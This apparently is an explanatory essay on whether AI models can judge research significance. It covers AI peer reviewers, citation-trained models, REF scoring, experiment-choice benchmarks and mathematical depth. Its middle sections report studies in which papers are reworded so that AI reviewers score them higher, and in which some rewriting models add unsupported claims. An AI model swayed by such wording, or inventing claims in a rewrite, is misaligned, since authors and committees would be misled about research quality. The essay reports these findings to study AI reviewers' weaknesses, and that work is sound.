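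Models from different families agree less. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers and found correlations of 0.15 to 0.66 between their ratings. Four reviewers rated at least 80% of the papers as worth accepting and the other two at most 17%, while ICLR 2026 accepted 27.4%.

Newer versions seem to be stricter for reasons other than importance. Guo sorted the weaknesses in each review by type. Complaints about significance appeared in 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's reviews but 21% of Opus 5.5's, and they fell from 42% to 8% between two Gemini models that showed a similar drop in acceptances. Complaints about novelty became much more common in the Claude models' reviews. A low rating from a recent model may therefore have little to do with whether the paper's question matters.

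Models can find the same fault and disagree about how much it matters. Four models noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section of a paper that had won an outstanding-paper award at ICML 2026, but two rated the paper 4, one 3 and one 2. Guo recommends using LLMs to raise possible problems and rank papers, and having people weigh the problems. Unlike Lu and colleagues' proposal, this has the models do some of the judging, because ranking papers means deciding which are better.

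Guo has also registered predictions for up to 1,000 randomly chosen submissions, to be checked when ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026. The check will test whether the models' percentiles predict acceptance as well as a single human reviewer's score does, and whether they improve predictions based on the average human score. It won't isolate significance, because the ICLR 2027 review form has no separate rating for it. In the nearest item, reviewers report how much they learned from the paper.

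## Can models predict which papers will have impact, or do they respond to wording?

Models can often tell which of two papers will collect more citations, at least when the difference is large. They also tend to score a paper higher after a rewrite that leaves its results unchanged. These findings are compatible because a model that has only a paper's text must judge it by its wording. The key question is whether the model responds to what the words say about the research or to how impressively they say it.

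### Training a model on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers would have more citations. From 2.1 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv through 2024, they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. Otherwise, a model could score well just by learning that older papers have more citations and that some fields cite more than others. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total, so a pair with 30 and 21 citations just qualified. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

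The trained model, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out some reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. Tong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and each round of training makes the successful attempts more likely. The model answered each pair eight times. Answer $i$ earned a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the training step then compared it with the other seven:

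$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to repeat the reasoning behind the two right answers. If all eight are right, it learns nothing from the pair. No one explains why one paper did better, so the model has to find a way of reasoning that happens to work.

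In the tests, the model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for the larger of the two main models (30 billion parameters).

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, by citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, by citations | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
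| Papers from September to December 2025 | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| ICLR submissions, by review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Papers ranked by online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, by citations | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model got 11 more pairs right per 1,000, a difference that could easily be chance. It did better than GPT-5.4 in physics and mathematics but worse in computer science, where GPT-5.4 reached 87.5%. So the training brought a fairly small model up to the level of a leading commercial one. Tong and colleagues compare their model only with other LLMs, so we don't know how well an expert scientist would do on the same pairs.

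### Could the model have known the answers?

An LLM may remember a famous paper's success from its original training instead of predicting it. This could affect the main test results for both GPT-5.4 and Scientific Judge. It can't affect the third row of the table, which covers papers from September 2025 onwards, because the base model came out on 30 July 2025. After further training, that model was almost as accurate on these papers as on the main test.

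A subtler leak, through the citation counts used for training, is harder to rule out. The training papers stop at 2024, but their citation counts seem to date from December 2025, so they reflect what researchers were citing during 2025. The model could have learned which topics were rising and applied that to papers from 2025, an advantage an editor in January 2025 would not have had. This leak probably explains little of the model's accuracy, because accuracy barely dropped on the pairs from late 2025, which are nearly free of the problem.

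A more serious limitation is that the papers in each pair were far apart. In the main test, one paper had to have at least twice as many citations as the other and lead by at least 32. The ICLR pairs are even easier. Tong and colleagues removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, then took the top and bottom tenth by review score. The median difference within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. An accuracy of 88.5% on such pairs means that the model can usually tell a paper reviewers rated highly from one they rated poorly. Committees spend most of their effort on papers in the middle, where the models that Konan and colleagues trained to predict acceptance did little better than guessing.

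### Significance or popularity?

Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over all future years. The 2025 papers in their study had about seven to nineteen months to collect citations. That is long enough for a paper on a fashionable topic to be cited, but too short to identify a classic that gains recognition slowly. Citations are also an imperfect proxy for significance in general.

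In one of their published examples, the model considered both significance and popularity. It correctly chose a new training algorithm over a new way of generating training data, partly because optimisation algorithms stay useful while methods for producing data change quickly. A human expert might give the same reason when judging significance, because a result matters more if other people can go on using it. But the model also considered "citation momentum", which is about popularity.

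The results on other measures are also mixed. A model trained only on citations became better at predicting Altmetric scores, which count mentions in places such as news, social media and policy documents. Tong and colleagues say these scores measure attention, not quality. But the model also became better at predicting reviewers' scores, and reviewers usually rate a paper before it has had time to collect many citations. Its training on physics and computer science helped less with biology preprints, where it judged only nine more pairs correctly out of 160.

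Two controlled comparisons show that the model learned more than which professors and broad topics get cited. Papers from famous groups attract citations for reasons unrelated to their content, and although the model isn't given authors' names, it could learn to recognise the topics those groups work on. Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, in the same subfield and the same quarter of the year, and another 245 pairs whose abstracts were close in meaning according to a separate text-comparison model. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across the two tests and two sizes of model.

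However, neither comparison controls for style. A professor's more successful paper may also have the more confident abstract, perhaps because the professor knew it was the better one and spent longer on it. To test whether the models rely on wording, one could rewrite all the abstracts in the same flat style and see how much accuracy falls.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of Scientific Judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. A panel of three LLMs, instructed to guess which ideas would be cited more, chose its ideas over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, so this is evidence that LLMs agree about which ideas sound likely to be cited.

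### Scoring articles for the UK's research assessment

Expert grades avoid some of the problems with citations. The largest studies that use them come from Mike Thelwall and colleagues, who have tested LLMs on articles from REF 2021. They give the model a lightly edited version of the human assessors' instructions and ask for a single grade from one star to four, so these studies can't isolate significance either.

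*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) compared Gemma 3's grades with expert-based scores for 104,187 articles in 34 fields. The correlation was positive in every field, though in four small fields it could have been due to chance. Averaged across fields, it was 0.239, compared with 0.252 for GPT-4o mini and 0.285 for GPT-4o. Most of these correlations are weak. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) summarises the correlations for GPT-4o mini as strongest in the health and physical sciences and weakest in the arts and humanities.

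The true correlations are probably higher, because Thelwall had only departmental averages to compare the grades with. Suppose that an article's quality is its department's average plus a personal deviation, and that a share $b$ of all variation in quality lies between departments. If the model's scores track both parts equally well and correlate with true quality at $c$, their correlation with the departmental average will be

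$$c\sqrt{b}$$

If a quarter of the variation lay between departments, an observed correlation of 0.285 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.57. Nobody outside the REF can check the value of $b$, so this example only illustrates how much the proxy could lower the observed correlation.

The proxy can also make a model look better at judging articles than it is. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* acknowledges that the reasoning only works if there is no bias. If strong departments tend to work on certain topics, or train their staff to write good abstracts, then a model that responds to topics or abstracts will agree with the departmental averages even if it can't tell a department's best article from its worst.

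*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the confidential internal ratings of 58 individual articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times, and their average scores correlated moderately with the school's ratings. So the models' agreement with experts doesn't come only from telling strong departments from weak ones. However, the sample was small and came from one department, and the study used the models as they were in March 2025.

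### Titles and abstracts work about as well as full texts

Langfeldt and colleagues also varied how much of each article the models could read. Some runs used only the title and abstract, so the models could not evaluate the full methods. Others used the full text, with or without references, and Gemini also received complete PDFs. No version was consistently better, and the PDFs, the only version with everything a reviewer would need, produced one of the lowest correlations. With 58 articles, the differences could be noise, but Kousha and colleagues report the same pattern from earlier work. Both groups conclude that the scores are guesses rather than evaluations.

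Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave an LLM reviewer only the titles of ICLR 2024 papers. On average, the title-only ratings matched or exceeded those of 42% of full papers.

It is fair to say that the models guess at rigour. A model that read only the sepsis paper's abstract couldn't know that the doctors chose the patients. "Guess" is less fair for significance, because judging significance means taking a paper's claims as given, and the abstract contains those claims. A specialist who picks two papers to read from a journal's contents page is using the same evidence, and we would still call that judging significance. All the articles in these studies had also passed peer review, so it was reasonable to assume that their claims were sound.

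More worryingly, the full text added very little. If the models were assessing the methods as well as the claims, reading the methods should have brought their grades closer to the experts'. They may fail to find the relevant parts of a long document, as Langfeldt and colleagues suggest, or they may base the grade on the summary and generate reasons for it afterwards. Given only abstracts, GPT-4o sometimes criticised articles for omitting details that were in the full text.

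In the written reports, Gemini also failed to judge the significance of one study. The school's reviewers thought the study might be useful where it was done but was unlikely to be noteworthy elsewhere. Gemini, given the full text, credited it with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues point out that authors nearly always present their topic as important, and the models seemed to accept this for every topic. Experts know which topics their field no longer cares about, which no author would mention in a paper.

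### Choosing experiments

All of these tests use finished papers. Researchers also need to judge which work is worth doing before they know how it will turn out, and the newest models have done better than experts on one test of this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. To measure judgement separately from programming skill, they had the same second model write the code every time.

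Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions as the models, with at least two experts per problem, and compared each model with the best human attempt. Each attempt could use a single high-end chip for 40 hours. A model counted as twice as efficient if it took 20 hours to reach a score that the expert needed all 40 hours to reach. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, but the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is very uncertain. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

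TasteVal tests a different skill from judging papers. The blog post *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is deciding how to solve it. TasteVal gives every participant the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn say they don't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, and judging a paper's significance mostly requires that ability. A model could be excellent at improving a language model's training data and still be unable to judge whether another paper on the topic is needed.

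TasteVal also lets the model see its score after an experiment and change course, so a bad choice wastes only a few hours. A reviewer makes one judgement and may wait years to learn whether it was right, if they ever do. Jaffe and Sherburn partly tested how much this feedback matters by hiding the scoring method and the scores on four of the problems. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had not faced the harder version, so the 0.54 understates how the model would compare with experts working under the same conditions.

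The transcripts offer some evidence against the idea that AI should do the checking. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether an improvement was real. The models matched or beat the experts at choosing what to try, but they were worse at judging whether a result was noise, which is a question of correctness.

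None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an idea without precedent in the literature. Most of the good ones combined known methods. But the human experts' submissions contained no unprecedented ideas either, so the result may be due more to the 40-hour problems than to AI.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) found less evidence of good taste. Six leading models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed follow-up experiments and ranked them. A separate system then attempted all 415 experiments, and three LLMs judged the results. The models' first choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would, but they were not shown to be better than taking whichever experiment the model had written down first. That rule may be hard to beat, because a model may well write its best idea first, and the LLM judges may have misjudged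 the value of the results. Still, a model may be good at refining a plan after feedback but add little by ranking its plans beforehand, which is closer to what a reviewer does.

Tests of strategic taste also face the problem of what to compare a model with. Anthropic has built such a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled with experienced researchers' preferences. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the labels 77% of the time. The labels record which proposals researchers prefer but, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, not what would have happened if someone had done the work.

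### Do claims of novelty raise scores?

If models accept authors' claims at face value, papers that claim more should score higher. Kousha and Thelwall looked for this pattern in the abstracts of 99,245 REF articles. They used a program to extract every common three-word phrase and Gemma 3 to pick out those that suggested a claim of novelty. Each then checked the list independently by hand, and they kept the 282 phrases that both considered clear, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5% of abstracts contained at least one of these phrases.

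These abstracts scored higher overall in all four of the REF's broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 of a star. The separate scores from GPT-5 mini are more informative:

| Difference in score for abstracts with a novelty phrase | Originality | Significance | Rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and life sciences | +0.116 | +0.023 | +0.002 |
| Engineering and physical sciences | +0.103 | +0.027 | −0.009 |
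| Arts and humanities | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.037 |

In the sciences, abstracts containing a claim to be first tend to get higher originality scores from GPT-5 mini, but almost the same significance scores. The model evidently doesn't just rate confident-sounding abstracts higher on everything, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants it to rate these qualities separately.

The study doesn't show whether the phrases caused the higher scores. Researchers who are the first to do something tend to say so, and a higher originality score for their work would be correct. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases, and ChatGPT tends to give longer abstracts higher scores. To separate the effect of wording from that of quality, Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's ranking of each article with the ranking of its department's average. Articles with novelty phrases did better in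 ChatGPT's ranking in 33 of 34 fields. But a department's average is the same for all its articles in a field, so it can't reflect the originality of any one of them. Articles that were more original than their department's usual work would produce the same pattern.

One small study that Kousha and Thelwall describe suggests that models may miss novelty that experts see. Machado (2026) had GPT-4o compare 139 research proposals submitted to the Austrian Science Fund and choose which to fund. Human decision-makers had favoured the proposals that reviewers rated as more novel, but GPT-4o did not.

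### Rewriting papers without changing the results

Testing whether wording causes higher scores requires changing only the wording. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly with machine-learning papers. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) changed the wording of full manuscripts but kept their methods, experimental settings and results fixed. Kousha and Thelwall report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make their claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious, and five LLMs then reviewed them. The assertive versions generally scored higher than the originals and the cautious ones lower, although the size of the effect varied between models.

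Some responses to wording are reasonable, and *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* notes that reviewers can legitimately reward clarity. But that doesn't justify lower scores for cautious wording, because a cautious version of a paper isn't worse than a bolder one with the same evidence. Authors who expect an AI reviewer would also learn to write less cautiously.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised one paper's score from 3 out of 10, a rejection, to 6, a weak acceptance, after changes to the paper's presentation. The two datasets, five methods and numerical results stayed the same. The model first wrote that the paper addressed "a genuine gap", but after the changes it called the work the first to address "a fundamental gap". Its assessment of originality and significance therefore changed even though the research had not. The paper was chosen as an illustration,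 so the typical effect is probably smaller.

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann and colleagues measured how much rewriting a paper typically changes its AI review scores. They gave an LLM each of 60 random ICLR 2026 submissions along with an AI review of it, and the LLM rewrote the paper in one pass, without human help, for about $0.25. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting and LLMs often prefer text like their own.

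An extra 0.45 points could move a paper past many others, because AI reviewers' scores tend to cluster, though it would not get a hopeless paper accepted. Some rewrites also changed more than the wording, adding interpretations that the rewriting model had made up and the experiments didn't support. Scores still rose on average, so the AI reviewers can't have been very good at noticing these additions.

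Baumann and colleagues gave the rewritten papers only to AI reviewers. Human reviewers might have been impressed too, as Cortes and Lawrence suspected NeurIPS reviewers were. The experiment shows that wording affects AI scores, but not whether it affects them more than human scores.

Rewording the abstract alone can raise a model's rating of a paper. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Kaneko (2026) that repeatedly reworded the abstracts of 640 rejected or unpublished manuscripts while trying to keep their meaning. Ratings from three LLMs went up, even though the models were given the full papers and only the abstracts had changed. This fits the finding that full texts add little to abstracts. It also suggests a problem for models like Scientific Judge, which use only titles and abstracts. Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Judge on abstracts whose authors did not know a model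 would read them. If journals started to use such a model, its accuracy would probably fall as authors learned which wording it scored highly.

### When AI reviewers resemble one another

Style also influences human reviewers, but a grand opening that wins over one may irritate another. Baumann and colleagues argue that such errors partly cancel when a committee combines its reviews, whereas AI reviewers tend to make the same errors, so a single rewrite can sway all of them.

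Their evidence for the similarity comes partly from all 75,800 reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions, about 21% of which a detection program had labelled as fully AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and language, then measured how close the lists were on a scale where identical texts score 1. Among reviews of different papers, the labelled reviews were only slightly more similar to each other than the rest were, with averages of 0.486 and 0.467. The difference was much larger when Baumann and colleagues generated new reviews of 60 papers under controlled conditions. GPT-5.1's reviews averaged 0.646 and human reviews 0.470. Some of the similarity comes from stock phrases. Claude wrote "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas none of the human reviewers' common phrases appeared in reviews of more than 1%.

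AI models share criticisms as well as harmless stock phrases. In Kim and colleagues' study of Nature-family papers, 20.9% of pairs of comments from two different models on the same paper made the same criticism, compared with 13.5% of pairs from within a single model's review. A second AI reviewer from another company therefore adds less than one might hope.

Agreement isn't a fault if the reviewers agree because they are right. In Baumann and colleagues' data, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with human scores. They think shared biases are the likelier explanation, but noisy human scores would also produce a low figure. Guo's results for ICLR suggest that two human reviewers of the same paper correlate at roughly 0.15. If people and AI reviewers were all measuring the same quality with independent errors, we would expect the correlation between the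 two groups to be about

$$\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.15} \approx 0.27$$

The actual figure is lower, which suggests that AI reviewers share a preference that human reviewers don't have. But the two inputs come from different sets of papers, and 0.15 and 0.27 aren't far apart for a sample of this size. Human disagreement explains a good part of the low correlation, and shared bias may explain the rest.

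### Famous names

The author list can also affect scores. Ye and colleagues found in 2024 that an LLM reviewed papers more favourably when they carried the names of well-known researchers. In a 2025 experiment by Howell and colleagues, which Kousha and Thelwall describe, GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they appeared to come from less prestigious institutions. Both experiments changed only the names, so prestige must have caused the difference. Both used older models, and newer ones may be better or worse.

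A well-known author's name carries some information, since people who have done important work are more likely to do more of it. A model that used the name might also predict citations better because readers respond to famous names too. This is a reason to be careful about using citation prediction to test judgement, since a model could get better at it while becoming less fair to an unknown author with an equally good paper.

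Hiding the names, as many conferences already do for human reviewers, may not be enough for LLMs. Kousha and Thelwall cite work in which ChatGPT's scores varied with the first author's country even though the model was not given the country, perhaps because topics and writing styles differ between countries. Newer models also sometimes recognise the paper, and with it the author, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Guo's tests.

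## Can a model tell a deep result from a routine one?

Mathematics is the clearest case for separating checking from judging, because a computer can verify a theorem's proof. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a theorem and every step of its proof. A small program at its core accepts the proof only if each step follows, by fixed logical rules, from axioms and earlier results.

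Once Lean has accepted a proof, only the theorem's interest and depth remain to be judged, and Lean's check doesn't measure either. Lean will accept a proof that 3,628 + 1,519 = 5,147, and a machine could go on listing true statements like that one by one. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, recalls that such listing was the first baseline in automated reasoning and that it yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

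### A proof without an explanation

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places certain zeros of a function on a single line, which limits how much the number of primes can differ from its expected value. Alpöge posted a four-page note and Lean code but no paper (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The code runs to about 17 million lines, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and two organisations that support Lean and its main library endorsed the proof the next day. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the hypothesis, but they don't have to referee the steps.

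Mathematicians didn't need a reviewer to tell them that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, since it has carried a million-dollar prize for years. A deep proof of it might explain why the zeros lie on one line, or contain an idea that works on other problems. Five days after the announcement, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that a complete human explanation was still missing. At that point, mathematicians knew that the theorem was true and important but couldn't yet say how deep its proof was.

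### Depth as difficulty

Mathematicians often call results deep but have no agreed definition. Arana (2014), in *On the Depth of Szemerédi’s Theorem*, found more than a hundred articles in one leading journal that use the word, in so many senses that it may not refer to a single quality. Tao (2007), in *What is good mathematics?*, lists 21 kinds of good mathematics, with separate entries for depth, rigour, insight, taste and usefulness. Tao, a Fields medallist, describes a deep result as one that is clearly non-trivial, for instance because it captures something subtle that simpler tools can't reach. He notes in a footnote that most of the qualities on his list are somewhat subjective. Rigour, which the proof assistant Lean can now check, is the notable exception he gives.

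The simplest account of depth is difficulty. Arana quotes the number theorist Daniel Shanks, who thought of a deep theorem as one whose proof "requires a great deal of work". Szemerédi's theorem, from 1975, is a good example. If $N$ is large enough, then however you choose 0.1% of the whole numbers from 1 to $N$, your choice will include 23 that are evenly spaced. The same holds for any other percentage and any other number in place of 23. Szemerédi's proof was so complicated that he included a flow chart.

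But a theorem can become easier to prove. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, recalls that G. H. Hardy called the prime number theorem deep in *A Mathematician's Apology*. The theorem estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and Hardy considered it deep because proving it took very advanced tools from another branch of mathematics, the theory of functions. Erdős and Selberg later proved it without those tools. Either their proof made the theorem less deep, or Hardy's reason for calling it deep was wrong.

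Szemerédi's theorem raises the same problem. *A Simple Combinatorial Proof of Szemerédi’s Theorem via Three Levels of Infinities* (Jin, 2023) proves it in only 27 pages. The journal's introduction to the paper attributes the theorem's status partly to its many proofs and the mathematics that grew out of them, and a shorter proof doesn't diminish either.

Results are also often difficult without being deep. Hardy thought that some theorems about whole-number solutions to equations were hard to prove but superficial, and Gangloff points out that a routine calculation can need a long proof. So the 17 million lines of code don't show that the Riemann proof is deep.

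### Depth as connection or explanation

Another account is that deep results connect things nobody expected to be connected. Szemerédi's theorem has four main types of proof, which draw on different areas of mathematics. Arana reports that Tao compared them to a Rosetta Stone, because a mathematician who knows one can carry knowledge into another field. Furstenberg's proof, for example, turned a question about numbers into one about how often a changing system returns to a similar state. Tao says this translation led to many further theorems, some of which had no known elementary proof in 2007.

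Surprise alone doesn't make a result deep, though. Furstenberg also used topology, the study of shape and continuity, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is short and the link unexpected, but few people would call the theorem deep because of it. Euclid had proved it in a few lines, and Hardy considered it very important but not very deep. Depth seems to depend on whether a connection keeps producing results that mathematicians want, and this can change. Arana gives the example of theorems about conic sections, which filled nineteenth-century textbooks and then lost most of their importance.

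Arana also tries to make one kind of surprise precise. Let $S$ measure how much order a statement expresses. A theorem would then be deep if

$$S(\text{premises}) \ll S(\text{conclusion})$$

Szemerédi's theorem seems to fit the inequality, because it finds evenly spaced numbers in a set that could be almost anything. Wiles's theorem that every elliptic curve arises from a modular form does not, because elliptic curves are already highly structured. A theorem in roughly the opposite direction, from modular forms to elliptic curves, is also deep, and the inequality can't hold in both directions. Nobody has defined $S$ in a way that matches practice, so a model couldn't simply calculate it.

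Depth could also be explanatory power. Ryan (2021), in *Szemerédi's Theorem*, argues that proofs using ideas from outside a theorem's own field tend to explain more, against a view dating back to Aristotle. If so, the two accounts of depth overlap. Tao says that later work revealed a split between structure and randomness behind Szemerédi's theorem. Roughly, a set that looks random contains evenly spaced numbers by chance, and any other set has enough structure to contain them. Szemerédi's original proof was too intricate for most readers to see this. Yet the committee that awarded Szemerédi the Abel Prize said that mathematicians recognised the proof's depth immediately, so they must have done so before they had the full explanation.

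Two proofs of the same result can also differ in interest. In December 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in two ways. Lean had accepted one of the proofs by the time Morrison (2026) wrote about them in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*. Morrison was most excited about the other, which uses tools Morrison had helped to develop, but joked that without a Lean proof it might be nonsense. Morrison is hardly neutral, but a link to an existing research programme is a normal reason to find a proof interesting, and Lean doesn't check for such links.

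### Do models and people find the same problems interesting?

Direct comparisons between people and models mostly concern interest, which is broader than depth. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) used eight high-school competition problems, a rewritten version of each, and two controls, for a total of 18. They recruited 63 people with college-level mathematics through a crowdsourcing site. Each person rated ten of the problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Twelve LLMs, including GPT-5 and o3, rated the same problems many times.

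The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation (the squared correlation, $R^2$) in people's average ratings. When the researchers split the people into two groups, one group's averages accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The best models therefore seem to agree with people about as well as the two groups agreed with each other.

The human figure is a low benchmark, however, because each half of the sample is noisier than the whole. If 72% is the uncorrected figure, the standard correction implies that a perfect predictor of average opinion would reach about 92%. The set was also small, and one of the controls was "What is 28 + 13?", on which raters would easily agree.

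The models' ratings of interest also closely tracked their ratings of difficulty. $R^2$ between the two was 0.47 for a typical person and 0.9 or more for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People's ratings are noisier, which explains some of the gap, but these models seem to rate harder problems as more interesting almost automatically. A reviewer who did that would overrate long calculations and underrate simple proofs like Euclid's.

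Models on their own also failed to reproduce the range of human opinion. If the people's ratings were split into two halves, each rating in one half would have to move 9.5 points on average to match the other half. GPT-5's ratings would have to move 21.2 points on average to match the people's. Combining four models' ratings reduced this to 9.1 points, so a panel of different models might be more useful than one.

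Mishra and colleagues also asked 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad to rate the importance of different reasons for finding a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. Their answers covered the whole scale, from "not important" to "very important". Most models, asked 50 times, chose only one or two levels for each reason.

None of this involves research mathematics. A good competition problem has a neat answer that somebody already knows, and enjoying it as a contestant is not the same as judging its depth.

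### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

Gangloff's November 2026 study uses real theorems. Mathlib, Lean's main library, contains thousands of theorems, and its contributors indicate which ones they value by listing some as the main results of a file, putting some on lists of important theorems, and referring to others by name. Gangloff tested how well a model and a formula could predict these choices.

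The formula gives theorem $x$ a score

$$I(x) = w_1\varphi_1(x) + w_2\varphi_2(x) + \dots + w_K\varphi_K(x)$$

Each $\varphi_k(x)$ is the theorem's rank within its subfield on one feature, such as the length of its statement or the number of subfields its proof draws on. The weights $w_k$ come from fitting the formula to the mathematicians' choices. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, was not fitted to those choices. It read a theorem and rated how significant working mathematicians would consider it.

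The table covers pairs of theorems from the same subfield, where mathematicians had singled out only one of the two. It shows how often each method ranked that theorem higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Main results of a file | Theorems on curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the chain of earlier results alone | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Formula | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
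| Qwen2.5-32B, statement only | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| Formula and model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

The model improved by three to five percentage points when it could also read the proof. It then matched the formula on main results and named theorems and beat it on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of which results textbooks and surveys treat as landmarks. That knowledge won't help with a new theorem.

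On 1,418 papers posted after its release, the model was slightly better than on older papers at picking out the results that authors had stated in their introductions, so memory doesn't fully explain its performance.

The formula's weights give some support to two of the accounts of depth. Theorems scored higher if their proofs were long relative to their statements, rested on a long chain of earlier results and drew on several subfields. But the distance between those subfields added nothing to the score, which fits poorly with the idea that depth lies in unexpected connections. Gangloff's measure of distance may be too crude.

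Most of these comparisons are easy, since a library is full of minor lemmas. In a harder test, an LLM wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems that mathematicians had singled out, such as special cases, weaker versions and routine generalisations. With the trivial variants removed, Qwen picked the real theorem 45% of the time, compared with 26% for a random choice. The formula reached 62% by using the text before the theorem in its file, which authors write to lead up to the result. Without that text, it scored much closer to chance.

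This is probably the closest thing to a test of whether a model can tell a deep result from a routine one. Qwen2.5-32B did better than chance but was usually wrong, though it dates from 2024 and is far weaker than the best models of December 2026. It was barely better than guessing at identifying a file's main definitions (55% against 50%). The best indicator of those was how much later work used them, which nobody can know when a definition is new.

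Being singled out isn't the same as being deep, either. The commutative law has a name because everyone uses it.

### Does finding a deep result show that a model can recognise one?

In August 2026 Anthropic described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by an unreleased version of Claude. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked it to try, and its first 650 ideas failed. After some encouragement, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2% by combining research that others had developed separately.

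Claude evidently noticed that its result might be important. Nobody had asked for a better bound, yet it searched 54 papers to see whether the result was new, offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. But recognising this result didn't take much sense of depth, because mathematicians had been trying to raise the bound for decades and Claude had raised it from 41.6 to 67.2. The later proof of the full hypothesis is no better evidence that Claude can recognise a deep result, because Riemann had chosen the problem and Alpöge steered the search, although Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion.

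If someone else has picked a deep problem, a system that tries thousands of ideas and keeps those that pass a check only needs to recognise correctness. In practice, there are far too many possible proofs to try blindly, so a model that succeeds must also be good at guessing which steps are promising. That takes judgement, but only about how to reach a known goal.

The results from Mishra and colleagues also suggest that a model can be good at writing interesting problems without being good at judging which ones are interesting. They had three models write competition problems and removed the invalid ones by hand. People found o3's problems about as interesting as Mistral 7B's, although Mistral 7B's ratings had been the closest to people's and o3's the furthest away. Agreeing with people about human-written problems didn't help models judge machine-written ones, either. The best correlation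 with human ratings on the machine-written problems was 0.34, which could have been chance. If that also holds for research, models might do worst at judging the many theorems that other models produce, which is where people most need help.

Researchers already use models to judge depth. *COMPOSE* (2026), a project on predicting future theorems, used a GPT model to score the predictions on qualities including novelty and "technical depth". The instructions defined technical depth as being non-trivial and mathematically meaningful, so a difficult but pointless lemma could score well.

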